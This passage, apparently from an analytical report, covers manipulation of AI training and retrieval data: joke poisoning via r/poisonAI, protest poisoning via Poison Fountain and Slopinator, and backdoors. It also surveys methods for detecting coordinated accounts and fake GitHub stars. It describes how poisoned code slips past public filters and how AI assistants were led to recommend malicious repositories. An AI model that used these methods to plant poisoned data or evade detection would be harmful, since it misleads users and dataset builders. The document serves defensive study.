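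The false answer and its two citations are well documented, but how the story got from Reddit to WKNA49 is less certain. Tom's Guide treats WKNA49 as a real news channel. RTVI's *Обманутый пользователями соцсети ИИ "похоронил" Трампа*, which follows the technology site Futurism, is more convincing because it gives more detail. It says the site imitates a local broadcaster, fills its pages with AI-generated stories and uses screenshots from r/poisonAI. The people who run the site may have been in on the joke, or they may have wanted cheap articles and copied one without caring whether it was true.

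Jokers want a quick result that they can share, so they target retrieval and need the trick to work only once. One person may be enough. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) describes a journalist who published a web page of made-up claims about his talent for eating hot dogs and had chatbots repeating them within a day.

They also leave plenty of evidence, because they enjoy being found out. Members of r/poisonAI publicly complained that other AI models had identified the story of Vance's death as satirical disinformation. Even without knowing about the subreddit, DuckDuckGo could have caught this answer by checking its citations. The cited ABC article was about a man in Ohio and mentioned neither Trump nor Vance.

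### Degrading models in protest

Poison Fountain, which drew press attention in January 2026, gives website owners text and code containing deliberate errors to pass on to AI crawlers. Its website describes machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and says, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). Landymore also relays an unconfirmed claim, from an anonymous source who spoke to The Register, that the participants work for major American AI companies.

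The protest may involve fewer people than the publicity suggests. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that the project's developer wrote 54% of the posts with a known author in the project's subreddit. Across all 25 communities, they identified 3,312 actions against AI, including posts that only discussed a tool. Of these, 4.6% involved data poisoning, and far more concerned tools that alter images so that models learn the wrong things from them.

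The researchers also collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026. A protester doesn't care which text a model learns, so the service can generate something new for each request, and 98% of the responses were unique. Removing duplicates would catch few of them. About two thirds of the code samples contained invented facts, misused software functions or broken logic. Yet 93.6% of the code passed the filters of StarCoder2, a public pipeline for preparing code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, the main site where programmers share their work.

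A code sample posted in the discussion under atomic128's *Poison Fountain*, on the programmers' forum Hacker News, calculates how large the Earth looks from a satellite. It has neat comments and sensible names, but it gives the Earth's radius as 7,381 km, about 1,000 km too much, and subtracts the satellite's altitude where it should add it. A filter that checks only layout and syntax would not catch these errors. To find them, a reviewer would have to know the radius or test the formula.

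It is unclear whether any of this has damaged a model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 564 documents in Common Crawl from three addresses that served the output of such tools, and one page in FineWeb. That page came from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated text. They traced the material no further than these two collections. One Hacker News commenter pointed out that backdoor experiments repeat the same trigger, while Poison Fountain's errors vary each time. A few hundred unrelated mistakes seem unlikely to teach a large model anything in particular. Other commenters thought that AI companies would easily filter the material out. The StarCoder2 result makes that less certain, although commercial developers may use stricter checks than public pipelines do.

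### Whether protest poisoning belongs with fraud

Critics of protest poisoning worry that it will harm people who use the models. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage", and one Hacker News commenter asked what would happen if someone died after taking medical advice from a poisoned model. A programmer who copies the wrong satellite formula suffers the same loss whether the person who planted it wanted money or wanted to stop AI. Protest poisoning is also dishonest in the same way as poisoning for profit, because the false code works only if it passes for real code.

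Its defenders can reply that fraudsters deceive people for gain, while the protesters have announced what they are doing and have nothing to sell. Website owners can also argue that AI crawlers harm their sites. *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes crawlers that send so many requests that they sometimes have the effect of an attack. Iocaine, a free program, answers them with nonsense to try to make the crawling unprofitable, while ordinary visitors still get the real page. It is not obvious that a site owner owes accurate text to a program that she never invited and that is costing her money.

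The defence is strong for nonsense that only unwelcome crawlers receive. It is much weaker for Slopinator, a tool that packages poisoned code as software projects and uploads them to GitHub, where people look for working code. A programmer who uses one of those projects has been deceived, even though nobody took her money. Protest poisoning can therefore resemble either self-defence or fraud, depending on who is likely to rely on the false text. This distinction matters to a platform deciding whether to ban the author, but not to someone cleaning a dataset, for whom wrong code is unwanted whatever the motive.

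### Starting from the likely goal

A visible beneficiary makes the search easier by leaving fewer items to examine. In the earlier example of 10,000 comments, the detector found 90 of the 100 planted ones but also flagged 90 honest ones, so its precision was 50%. If all the planted comments promote a product and only 900 of the honest ones name one, the investigator can examine just those 1,000 comments. At the same error rates, the detector still finds 90 planted comments but flags only about 8 honest ones, which raises its precision to 92%.

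That is optimistic, because honest enthusiasts resemble paid ones more than other users do. If the detector were five times as likely to flag them, precision would be about 69%, still better than before. The brand is only a starting point, because the comment may have come from a satisfied customer, a reseller on commission, or even a competitor trying to get the brand banned. The r/biohackers moderators rely largely on spotting patterns by eye and are afraid of punishing honest members.

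A backdoor has no product name that developers can search for, so they have to look for unusual repetition across the whole dataset or test the finished model. With protests and jokes, it makes sense to start with the organisers, who often explain in public what they are doing and where. But blocking the original source is not enough, because r/poisonAI's story reached DuckDuckGo through another site, and website owners can serve Poison Fountain's output from their own addresses.

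The table gives the typical pattern for each goal. The amounts are rough, and a patient manipulator can avoid some of the traces.

| Goal | Main route | Text needed | How long it must last | Who gains | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a product | Retrieval | A sentence may do for one question; many posts for steady sales | As long as the product is on sale | The seller, usually visible | Brand name, repeated praise, accounts with a prepared history |
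| Harming a rival or person | Retrieval | Little, if few other pages discuss the victim | Until the damage is done | Any of several rivals or enemies | Named victim and hidden accuser; sometimes only reports and votes |
| Moving a price | Retrieval and live social posts | A short burst | Hours or days | Holders of the asset, or those betting against it | Posts timed between purchases and sales |
| Spreading a political narrative | Both | Large amounts on many subjects | Months or years; may continue after exposure | A state, party or movement, often deniable | The same claims across supposedly separate sources |
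| Installing a backdoor | Training | About 250 documents in one experiment | Through filtering and all later training, in secret | Whoever knows the trigger | Perhaps a recurring trigger; no visible beneficiary |
| Degrading models in protest | Training | A continuous supply, with unknown effect | As long as crawlers keep coming | A cause, seldom a business | Public appeals; well-formed text with wrong content |
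| Joking | Retrieval | One page to a few dozen posts | Long enough for a screenshot | The jokers, who get a laugh | Open organising, absurd details, citations that don't support the claim |

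## Finding accounts that act together

A paid comment about vitamins can look ordinary, and so can the account that posted it. Someone has to compare accounts to notice that twenty of them linked to the same three obscure supplement shops last month. Researchers usually compare accounts by building a similarity network.

Early systems each compared one kind of action, such as shared links or posting times. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2021) showed that several of these systems were special cases of one general procedure, which many later studies have adopted. The procedure needs no labelled examples of fake accounts, but it does require data on which posts came from the same account, which training datasets usually lack.

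### Building a similarity network

An investigator first chooses a trace, a kind of recorded action that members of a hidden group are likely to have in common. The trace might be the links they share, the order of their hashtags, the images they post, when they post, or the votes or stars they give. The investigator then builds a table of how often each account shared each item, with a row for each account and a column for each item.

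Thousands of strangers may share the same news story, so a match on a rare item is better evidence than a match on a popular one. The usual weighting formula, called TF-IDF, is:

weight = times the account shared the item × ln(all accounts / accounts that shared the item)

Suppose the data cover 10,000 accounts. Five of them shared a link to an obscure vitamin shop, and 5,000 shared a link to a popular news story. An account that shared each link once gets these weights:

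vitamin shop: ln(10,000 / 5) = ln 2,000 ≈ 7.6

news story: ln(10,000 / 5,000) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The investigator then calculates the cosine similarity of each pair of accounts by multiplying the two accounts' weights for each item, adding up the results, and dividing by the product of the two rows' lengths. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The score runs from 0, for accounts with no items in common, to 1, for accounts that shared the same items in the same proportions.

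Two accounts that shared both links have identical rows, so they score 1. Now take two accounts that both shared the news story but linked to different shops, each of which only five accounts mentioned. They match only on the news story, and their score is:

0.69² / (7.6² + 0.69²) ≈ 0.48 / 58.2 ≈ 0.008

Without the weights they would have scored 0.5, because half of each account's links match.

A score of 1 can still be weak evidence of coordination, because cosine similarity compares proportions and ignores how active the accounts are. Two accounts that each shared only the news story also score 1. Investigators therefore start by dropping accounts with few actions. Pacheco and colleagues set the minimum between five and ten actions, depending on the trace.

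The 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs. The investigator links the pairs that score above a threshold and looks for groups in the resulting network. The simplest kind of group is a connected component, a set of accounts that can all be reached from one another by following links. A component can include two accounts with nothing in common if both resemble a third. Many researchers therefore use algorithms that look for sets of accounts with many links among themselves and few to anyone else. Finally, people read the posts and profiles in each group, because the network cannot show whether the accounts are deceiving anyone.

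### Choosing a trace

Pacheco and colleagues tried the procedure on five sets of data from Twitter, now called X.

| Trace | Data | Rule for linking two accounts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usernames | 54 million records from a bot-checking service | Both had used the same username | 7,879 linked accounts |
| Images | Hong Kong protests, 2,945 accounts | Top 1% of similarity scores | 315 accounts in three groups, one for the protests and two against |
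| Hashtag sequences | 2018 US midterm elections | Same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day | 1,809 accounts in 617 daily groups |
| Retweets | The White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer organisation, 11,669 accounts | Top 0.5% of scores | One group for the organisation and one against |
| Posting times | 25 cryptocurrencies, 887,239 accounts | Top 0.5% of scores, using 30-minute intervals | Groups promoting coins, and a lot of unrelated spam |

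Swapping usernames is suspicious in itself. When a Twitter user gives up a name, another account can take it. In March 2017, 23 accounts took the same name within five days. The name had been in the news two years earlier because of an offensive tweet about President Obama. The researchers suspect that someone was trying to keep the persona alive after people had reported it. Six other accounts passed around seven names, some of which seemed to belong to supporters of Donald Trump and others to his opponents. These accounts appeared to be raising money from both sides.

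Shared hashtag sequences are less clear evidence of manipulation. The largest group on 22 October 2018 was 404 accounts that posted through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president whenever someone died from gun violence. Many of its users were presumably real people who wanted stricter gun laws. The same rule also linked two accounts advertising an online casino that day. It correctly detected coordination in both cases, but telling the campaigners from the advertisers required reading the tweets.

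A search for bots would have missed many of these accounts. In two of the three cases where Pacheco and colleagues could check, most of the coordinated accounts had bot scores typical of humans. Other studies differ on how much bots and coordinated accounts overlap. *X under Musk's leadership* cites research that found a strong overlap, but also a study of the 2019 UK election that found little overlap.

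A trace that reveals coordination on one platform may fail on another. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (Luceri, Salkar et al., 2025) examined about 793,000 videos that 238,000 users posted in August and September 2024, before the US presidential election. Reposts are rare on TikTok, so the researchers compared hashtag sequences, posting times, linked websites, the words spoken in videos, and several ways of responding to other people's videos. For hashtags and websites, they kept only the top 2% of accounts by eigenvector centrality, which is high for accounts that closely resemble many others, especially well-connected ones.

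In August, comparing hashtag sequences revealed 68 accounts, all with a similarity of 1 to one another. All their usernames began with the name of the same presidential candidate, whom the researchers do not identify. The accounts posted within five minutes of each other, their videos had the same watermark, and over a third of the videos used synthetic voices. The usernames and the watermark are particularly good evidence because they were not used to select the accounts. Comparing linked websites revealed a different group that promoted a film about another candidate and grew from 16 accounts in August to 33 in September.

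Posting times revealed a more varied set of groups. One group sold merchandise for both parties, another copied stock-market videos, and a third asked for donations to families in Gaza and added election keywords to its descriptions, probably to reach more viewers. Replies did not help because they led to committed partisans who argued with their opponents but did not post at the same times or use the same material.

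The researchers also reported in 2025 that comparing transcripts had not worked. In the version published in May 2026, which covers 1.35 million videos, they built their networks partly from repeated speech segments and no longer listed transcripts among the failures. The first result may therefore have had more to do with how they compared the speech, or how much of it they had, than with TikTok itself.

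### Choosing a time window

Timing can help reveal coordination because independent people rarely do the same thing at the same moment repeatedly. Pacheco and colleagues found that short time intervals made coincidences less likely but produced far fewer matches and required more computation. Intervals as long as a day produced many false matches. They chose 30 minutes for the cryptocurrency tweets, while Luceri and colleagues used intervals of about five minutes.

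Fixed intervals can separate posts made close together. With half-hour intervals that start on the hour, posts at 11:59 and 12:01 don't match, but posts at 12:01 and 12:29 do. A sliding window removes this problem but still has a sharp cutoff. If the window is 30 minutes long, posts 29 minutes apart match and posts 31 minutes apart don't.

Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, let the evidence fade gradually instead. They add up the following quantity for every matching action by two accounts:

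e^(−β × time gap) / (accounts that performed the action − 1)

β sets how fast the evidence weakens as the time gap grows. If β is 0.1 per minute, a gap of one minute contributes 0.90 before the division, and a gap of 30 minutes contributes 0.05. The division reduces the weight of popular items, as TF-IDF does. The divisor is 4 for the vitamin link, which five accounts shared, and 4,999 for the news story.

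Iannucci and colleagues choose β separately for hashtags, mentions, retweets and links, each time taking the value that splits the network most cleanly into groups, so an investigator doesn't have to know in advance how quickly an operation works. But a clean split does not prove that the groups are real because, as the researchers acknowledge, their algorithm assigns every account to some group, including genuine users who resemble each other only by chance.

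They then compared 20 methods, including variants of their own, on 26 labelled datasets of information operations. Their combination of all four kinds of action had the best average rank, 3.12, on one measure, which gives higher scores to large groups made up mostly of accounts from the operation. A simpler method that looked for shared mentions within a sliding window averaged 3.38 on that measure but did better across all six measures, with an average rank of 4.74 against 5.10. Fading weights thus seem to offer little over a good fixed window. The combined method's advantage is that it doesn't require guessing beforehand that mentions are the right action to look at.

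The comparison also suggests that a time window can be too narrow. Methods that linked accounts for rapid retweets had an average rank of 11.08 with a limit of 60 seconds, 12.77 with 30 seconds and 13.65 with 10 seconds. Very quick retweets may be more suspicious individually, but too few accounts make them to reveal the groups. Hashtag sequences, which had worked well on TikTok, ranked 18th of the 20.

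### Setting the threshold against chance

A cut-off such as the top 0.5% of scores always links some accounts, whatever they have done. Pacheco and colleagues suggested a more principled test, which they left for future work. It would go as follows:

1. Record how many items each account shared and how many accounts shared each item.
2. Randomly swap who shared what, while keeping those totals the same.
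3. Recompute the similarity of every pair of accounts.
4. Repeat this many times, and count how often a pair is at least as similar in the shuffled data as in the real data.

The resulting fraction is a p-value. A low p-value means that chance would seldom make these two accounts so similar. As with the null model by Silva and colleagues, it does not rule out a shared interest as the reason for the similarity.

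The number of pairs creates a further difficulty. In the example with 10,000 accounts, the probability that two particular accounts are both among the five that shared the vitamin link is:

(5 / 10,000) × (4 / 9,999) ≈ 1 in 5 million

That would be impressive if the investigator had suspected those two accounts beforehand. But there are 50 million pairs, and testing them all and accepting p-values below 1% would pass about 500,000 even if every account acted independently. Any five accounts that share a link also form ten matching pairs.

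The Bonferroni correction, a strict remedy, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Dividing 5% by 50 million gives a threshold of one in a billion, which two accounts can normally pass only by matching on several rare items. Measuring so small a probability directly would take about a billion shuffles, so in practice the investigator needs a mathematical approximation or a less strict correction.

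### Combining weak clues

*Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (Smith, Ehrett and Warren, 2024) presents a method for investigators who have only the posts on one topic and each author's basic profile. The method starts from five warning signs, none of which is proof on its own: an empty profile description, fewer than 100 tweets in total, text that several accounts repeat, unusual posting software, and more than 100 tweets a day.

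They first look for hashtags whose users show these signs unusually often, and keep the 40 most suspicious. A statistical model then sorts the accounts into one large group with average habits and a few small groups with unusual habits. The model uses Bayes' rule, which updates a probability given new evidence, to estimate the probability that each account belongs to one of the small groups.

Tweets about Xinjiang, the Chinese region where many Uyghurs live, show why detection has to combine clues. About 1,200 accounts in this discussion belonged to one Chinese operation, and some 450,000 did not. About 98% of the operation's accounts had no profile description, compared with 21% of the others, and 93% used the hashtag #xinjiang, compared with 12%. If the two traits are independent among ordinary users, a search for accounts with both would find about 1,090 from the operation and 11,300 others.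 Precision would be about 9%, which is some thirty times better than picking accounts at random but still means that over nine in ten flagged accounts would be innocent.

The full model does better because it covers many more combinations. Smith and colleagues scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold drops and recall rises. Random guessing scores about the base rate, so unlike AUROC, this measure reflects how hard it is to find something rare.

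| Topic | Share of accounts in the operations | Warning signs only | Hashtags only | Both | Both, with labelled accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang | 0.30% | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Hong Kong | 0.21% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 2020 US election debates | 0.053% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Black Lives Matter | 0.17% | 0.0055 | 0.083 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

The researchers describe these results as 76 to 580 times better than guessing. The 580 figure is for the election debates, where the score was only 0.31, so a moderator trying to catch most of the operation would still face many false alarms. The results also varied between runs, so the researchers averaged 20 or 40 runs for each topic. The journal version of March 2025 adds that the method detected the operations much better than two existing methods that also work without labels.

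### Comparing accounts by compression

Loru, Di Marco and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression-Based Approach to Detecting Automated and Coordinated Behavior on Social Media*, replace the table and the cosine with gzip, a common program for compressing files. They write each account's actions as one long string, for example the identifiers of all the posts it retweeted, in order. Because gzip saves space by storing repeated sequences only once, two similar strings take up little more room together than either does alone. The distance between strings x and y is:

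distance = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

C is the compressed size, and xy is the two strings joined together. Suppose each account's string compresses to 1,000 bytes. If the joined string compresses to 1,100 bytes, the distance is 0.1 and the accounts are very similar. If it compresses to 1,950 bytes, the distance is 0.95 and they have almost nothing in common.

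The same procedure works for retweets, for text in any language and for the time between posts. But the strings don't include how popular each item is, so a match on a viral post counts as much as a match on one that hardly anyone saw.

Loru and colleagues tested the method on a state-backed operation in Honduras, using the 2,100 most active retweeters in the data. They classified an account as inauthentic if its distance from at least one other account was below 0.3. The result was an F1 score of 0.87. F1 combines precision and recall into one number and is high only if both are high:

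F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An earlier method had scored 0.91 on the same data. On two collections of bots and genuine accounts, the compression method scored 0.84 and 0.89, while the best earlier methods scored 0.87 and almost 1.

These scores depend on a threshold that the researchers picked using the labels. The best value was 0.3 for Honduras, 0.7 for the first collection of bots and 0.95 for the second. On the Honduras data, any threshold from 0.2 to 0.6 gave an F1 above 0.82, but the best values for the two bot collections fall outside that range. An investigator with new data and no labels would not know which threshold to use.

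### The problem with labels from takedowns

Most of the labels in this research come from platforms. Twitter published archives of accounts it had removed and attributed to states, and researchers added ordinary users who discussed the same topics at the same time. They then score a detector higher for flagging the removed accounts and lower for flagging any others.

This gives higher scores to detectors that flag the same accounts as the platform. Suppose an operation runs 200 accounts and the platform has removed 100 of them. Detector A was trained on earlier removals and is good at finding accounts like those. Detector B finds the removed accounts and the remaining 100 equally well.

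| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Removed accounts flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Undiscovered accounts flagged | 10 | 70 |
| Honest accounts flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Measured precision | 82% | 47% |
| True precision | 91% | 93% |
| Measured recall | 90% | 70% |
| True recall | 50% | 70% |

The test makes A look far better because it counts B's 70 discoveries as mistakes and leaves undiscovered accounts out of recall. B is the better choice for finding operations that the platform has missed.

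Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their scores assume Twitter had found every account in each operation and that no other operation was active. They point out that any real discoveries beyond Twitter's list would lower their measured precision. TikTok had removed only a small fraction of the accounts that Luceri and colleagues considered suspicious, so a test set based on TikTok's removals would label most of those accounts honest.

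The labelled accounts can also be too easy to tell apart. Loru and colleagues warn that their test data may be outdated or may exaggerate the difference between suspicious and legitimate users. One of their collections consists mostly of tweets from 2012 and 2013. Iannucci and colleagues note that labelled datasets often cover only one known type of operation, or mostly one platform. Detectors that score well on retweets may do so partly because retweets are what researchers have been able to collect.

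People can check a sample of the flagged accounts by hand, as Pacheco and colleagues did for three of their five traces. This estimates precision without relying on the platform's decisions, but it cannot measure recall. Simulations can measure both. Iannucci and colleagues created six fake accounts and 40 ordinary ones, and their method separated the two groups almost perfectly. However, a simulated operation behaves only in ways its designers have thought of.

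### Testing a claim of cooperation between states

Researchers can wrongly conclude that accounts work together even when all the accounts do belong to influence operations. *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations*, by Wang and colleagues, reported deliberate cooperation among thirteen states, based on retweets, mentions and replies between accounts run by different states. But people who discuss the same wars and elections also interact a great deal without any plan.

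In *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on 26 campaigns from 16 countries, comparing each campaign with ordinary users who had posted about the same topics in the same period. When they simply added up the activity of each state's accounts, some states seemed connected. Qatar appeared close to the joint operation of Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, and Russia, China and Iran shared many of the same items.

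The researchers then asked whether the operations' accounts were more closely connected across borders than ordinary users were. For retweets and replies, they gave each account a score:

score = (its interactions with the other state / all its interactions) × (its interactions with the other state / posts by the other state)

An account that retweets 20 posts, 10 of them from a campaign that published 50, scores 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, because half of its retweets come from the campaign and it retweeted a fifth of the campaign's posts. An account that retweets 2,000 posts, 10 of them from a campaign that published 5,000, scores 0.00001. Ten retweets are therefore much stronger evidence in the first case. The researchers compared cosine similarities for shared retweets, links, hashtags and text, and for very fast retweets.

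They ran 197 tests and found no statistically significant sign of cooperation. The retweets between Qatar and the Egyptian and Emirati operation had a p-value of 0.49, so a difference at least that large would arise about half the time if the operations' accounts behaved no differently from ordinary users. The lowest p-value among the pairs they list as potentially coordinated was 0.39, for Armenia and Russia.

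This undermines the original evidence but does not prove that states never cooperate. Comparison users were available for only some known operations, and choosing them by hashtag may have made the groups too broad or too narrow. The tests also compared all the accounts of two states at once, so they could miss cooperation between a handful of accounts among thousands. Still, the connections that had looked like cooperation between states were no stronger than those among ordinary people who cared about the same subjects. A detector without such a comparison group can easily mistake shared interests for coordination.

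### What a data buyer can do without account identifiers

A developer who receives only text cannot fill in the rows of the table. Fifty comments recommending the same vitamin shop may come from fifty customers or from one employee.

The developer doesn't need real usernames to tell the difference. A platform could replace each name with a random code, as long as it uses the same code for all of an account's posts. Pacheco and colleagues used anonymised data in their retweet and posting-time studies and still found coordinated groups, although they could not check whether the accounts were bots. But codes would have hidden the matching usernames that helped to expose the 68 TikTok accounts. If the platform issued new codes for each thread or each month, the developer would also lose most of the repeated behaviour that makes coordination visible.

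Without any codes, a developer can still compare websites, because web datasets normally keep the page address. Each site becomes a row in a table, and the columns are the articles it published or the obscure pages it linked to. Pacheco and colleagues mention that they had found networks of sites posing as independent news sources by looking for similar text within short periods. The developer may have to leave out the timing, because a crawl date is a poor substitute for the time of publication. It would make sense to compare the sites before removing duplicates, since deduplication discards the matching copies.

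Comparing websites does not work for Reddit comments, because they all have the same domain. The developer could instead look for the same rare links or brands across supposedly unrelated threads. This might show where a campaign had been active, but it would also connect honest threads about the same product, and it could not show how many people were involved. Matching passages in the comments are another clue, unless the manipulator has paraphrased them.

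The platform could also build the network itself and attach a score to each comment. It has connection records that no buyer will see, and it could share the scores without revealing who wrote what. The buyer would then depend on the platform's threshold and definition of manipulation. A company that sells its users' conversations also has a commercial reason not to report that many of them are fake, so the buyer would want an independent auditor to check a sample.

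## Detecting bots and bought engagement

Votes, stars and links affect which text reaches an AI system. Twenty comments that praise a vitamin brand may have little effect at the bottom of a thread, so whoever planted them has a reason to buy upvotes too, from accounts that may never post any text.

### How engagement affects AI data

Developers have long used engagement as a proxy for quality. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, about 8 million web pages linked from Reddit posts that had earned at least 3 karma, the points Reddit gives for votes. A handful of fake accounts could have pushed a page over that threshold. For GPT-3, a year later, OpenAI trained a classifier to pick out Common Crawl pages that resembled WebText and other reference collections, so Reddit votes influenced the selection even of pages that had never been posted there. The quality classifier for DataComp-LM, an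 open research dataset from 2024, learned partly from high-scoring posts in r/ExplainLikeImFive. A few bought votes would hardly change such a classifier, because it learns from many examples.

Links already matter when pages are being collected. Common Crawl uses the links between sites to help decide which pages to fetch, so a group of sites that link to one another may get more of their pages into the archive.

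The obvious measure of engagement for code is the GitHub star, which users give a repository (a project's collection of files) to bookmark it or show approval. Ben Allal, Li, Kocetkov and colleagues (2023), in *SantaCoder*, tested whether starred code makes better training data. They kept only files from repositories with at least 5 stars, which removed over 60% of the data, and the resulting model performed worse. When it had to restore a missing line in a function, the share of exact matches fell from 64% to 54% for Java, from 61% to 57% for JavaScript and from 42% to 37% for Python. The smaller dataset probably doesn't fully explain the drop, because on another test the model fell behind early in training, before a shortage of data should have mattered much. OpenCoder, a code model from 2024, gave stars a smaller role. Its developers used them to choose which of several identical files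 to keep, so a bought star could not change the text that was kept.

Fake popularity can affect AI systems within hours through retrieval. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a malicious repository that imitated an OpenAI release and appeared among the top trending repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that it had 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, though HiddenLayer thought these numbers were almost certainly inflated.

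AI assistants have recommended malicious repositories, but it is unclear whether stars are the reason. The security company Island found that Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all surfaced repositories from a campaign of about 7,600, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026). One repository in that campaign copied a project with over 67,000 stars but had only 63 itself. In October 2026 Island reported on another 88 repositories with faked stars and development histories. ChatGPT and Google's AI Overview each recommended one of them, but Neely (2026) notes in *Manufactured credibility meets AI-assisted discovery (Island)* that Island could not tell which signal led to the recommendation.

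In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026) tested whether extra stars lead people to download new Python packages. They randomly chose 100 of 622 packages, asked acquaintances to star them, and bought 50 stars for each of 25 packages in this group. Compared with the untouched packages, the median star count rose by 20 for packages without bought stars and by 69 for those with them. Downloads did not differ detectably at any point in the next five months, up to October 2023. A second experiment, which raised the median download count from about 20 to 100, had no detectable effect either. Larger purchases might work, and the researchers suggest that the danger may be greater when AI agents choose software with less human scrutiny.

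### Is an account automated?

A bot detector examines one account at a time. Typical features include the account's age, how often and how regularly it posts, how many accounts it follows compared with how many follow it, whether its profile is empty, and how repetitive its text is. The detector learns from accounts that people have labelled as bots or humans.

Researchers at Indiana University developed Botometer, the best-known bot detector, for Twitter. It combined more than a thousand features into a score, and many studies counted every account above some threshold as a bot. Live scoring ended after Twitter restricted access to its data in 2023.

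A high Botometer score meant that an account resembled the bots in the training data, not that it was probably a bot. In 2020 Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser published a test of Botometer on 4,134 accounts known to be bots or humans. They collected scores over three months and found them imprecise, particularly for German accounts. Scores also varied over time, so the same account could be classified as a bot one week and a human another. They concluded that most social science studies using the tool would unknowingly count many humans as bots and vice versa.

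Even a stable and accurate detector raises many false alarms when bots are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 accounts are bots, and a detector finds 95% of the bots but also flags 2% of the humans:

bots flagged = 100 × 0.95 = 95

humans flagged = 9,900 × 0.02 = 198

precision = 95 / (95 + 198) ≈ 32%

About two thirds of the flagged accounts belong to people. Catching every bot would raise precision only to 34%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to 91%. A platform that bans accounts automatically should therefore prioritize reducing false positives over catching the few bots it still misses.

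Narrowing the search helps here, as it did with comments that name a product. If 20% of the accounts that upvoted a vitamin thread are bots, the original detector, with the same error rates, has a precision of 92% on those accounts.

Language models weaken some of the usual clues, because they can write a new comment every time and keep up a consistent personality. Evidence on how well such accounts evade detection is mixed. In *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) review research from 2019 to 2024 and cite evasion rates of up to 29.6% in one study and detection accuracy above 98% in another. These figures come from different experiments, so they don't show whether detectors or bots have the advantage. Accuracy is also a poor measure when bots are rare, because a program that labels every account human is 99% accurate if 1% of accounts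 are bots.

A case from Reddit suggests that readers cannot be relied on to notice AI-written comments. In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a community for debating opinions, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,000 comments there with the help of language models. According to the researchers' draft paper, no user had suggested that AI might have written them. Readers see only the comments and profiles, so the lack of suspicion they expressed is weak evidence of what Reddit could find in its connection logs.

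### Did many accounts boost the same items?

Sellers of engagement have to deliver it on time, and they reuse accounts across customers unless they create new ones for every order. As a result, fifty accounts may star the same ten repositories, with each repository receiving its fifty stars within a few days. Researchers call this pattern lockstep. A similarity network might also reveal it, but a lockstep search looks directly for a group of accounts and the group of items they boosted.

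CopyCatch is an algorithm of this kind that Facebook used against fake likes. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, adapted it to stars. They looked for at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories such that every repository had received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. The 25 accounts could differ from one repository to the next, and so could the 30 days. The search works roughly as follows:

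1. Start with a few repositories and a provisional time window for each.
2. Find the accounts that starred them within those windows, and other repositories that the same accounts starred together.
3. Adjust the windows and the membership to make the group as large as possible.
4. Repeat until the group stops growing, and keep it if it has enough accounts and repositories.

Checking every possible group among hundreds of millions of stars would take far too long, so the algorithm makes the best available improvement at each step and can miss some groups.

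FRAUDAR, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published in 2016, ignores time and looks for a dense subgraph, a set of accounts and items with unusually many links between them for its size:

density = total weight of the links inside the set / (accounts in the set + items in the set)

If every link has a weight of 1, fifty accounts that all starred the same ten repositories have a density of 500 / 60, or about 8.3. A thousand ordinary users who each starred two of 500 repositories have a density of 2,000 / 1,500, or about 1.3. FRAUDAR starts with all accounts and items and repeatedly removes the one whose removal leaves the highest density. When nothing remains, it returns the densest set it found.

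Fake accounts often star famous projects as well, to look normal. This does not hide them from FRAUDAR, because those links go outside the set of 60 and don't change its density. FRAUDAR also gives less weight to links to popular items, so the crowd around a famous project does not hide the smaller group. On a Twitter network with 1.47 billion follow links, FRAUDAR found a group of more than 4,000 accounts, most of which had tweets showing they used follower-selling services.

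A seller could escape CopyCatch by spreading each order over several months, but this would not help against FRAUDAR. However, fifty astronomers who have starred the same ten astronomy programs over the past five years also form a dense set. They are less likely to trigger CopyCatch because their stars are spread out in time.

### Fake stars on GitHub

He and colleagues built a tool called StarScout and ran it on GHArchive, a public record of activity on GitHub, from July 2019 to December 2024. Alongside the lockstep search, StarScout looks for throwaway accounts, which starred one repository and did at most one other thing, in the same repository on the same day. Many real newcomers also try GitHub once and leave, so the researchers counted such stars only in repositories with at least 50 of them. Sellers often won't take an order for fewer than 50.

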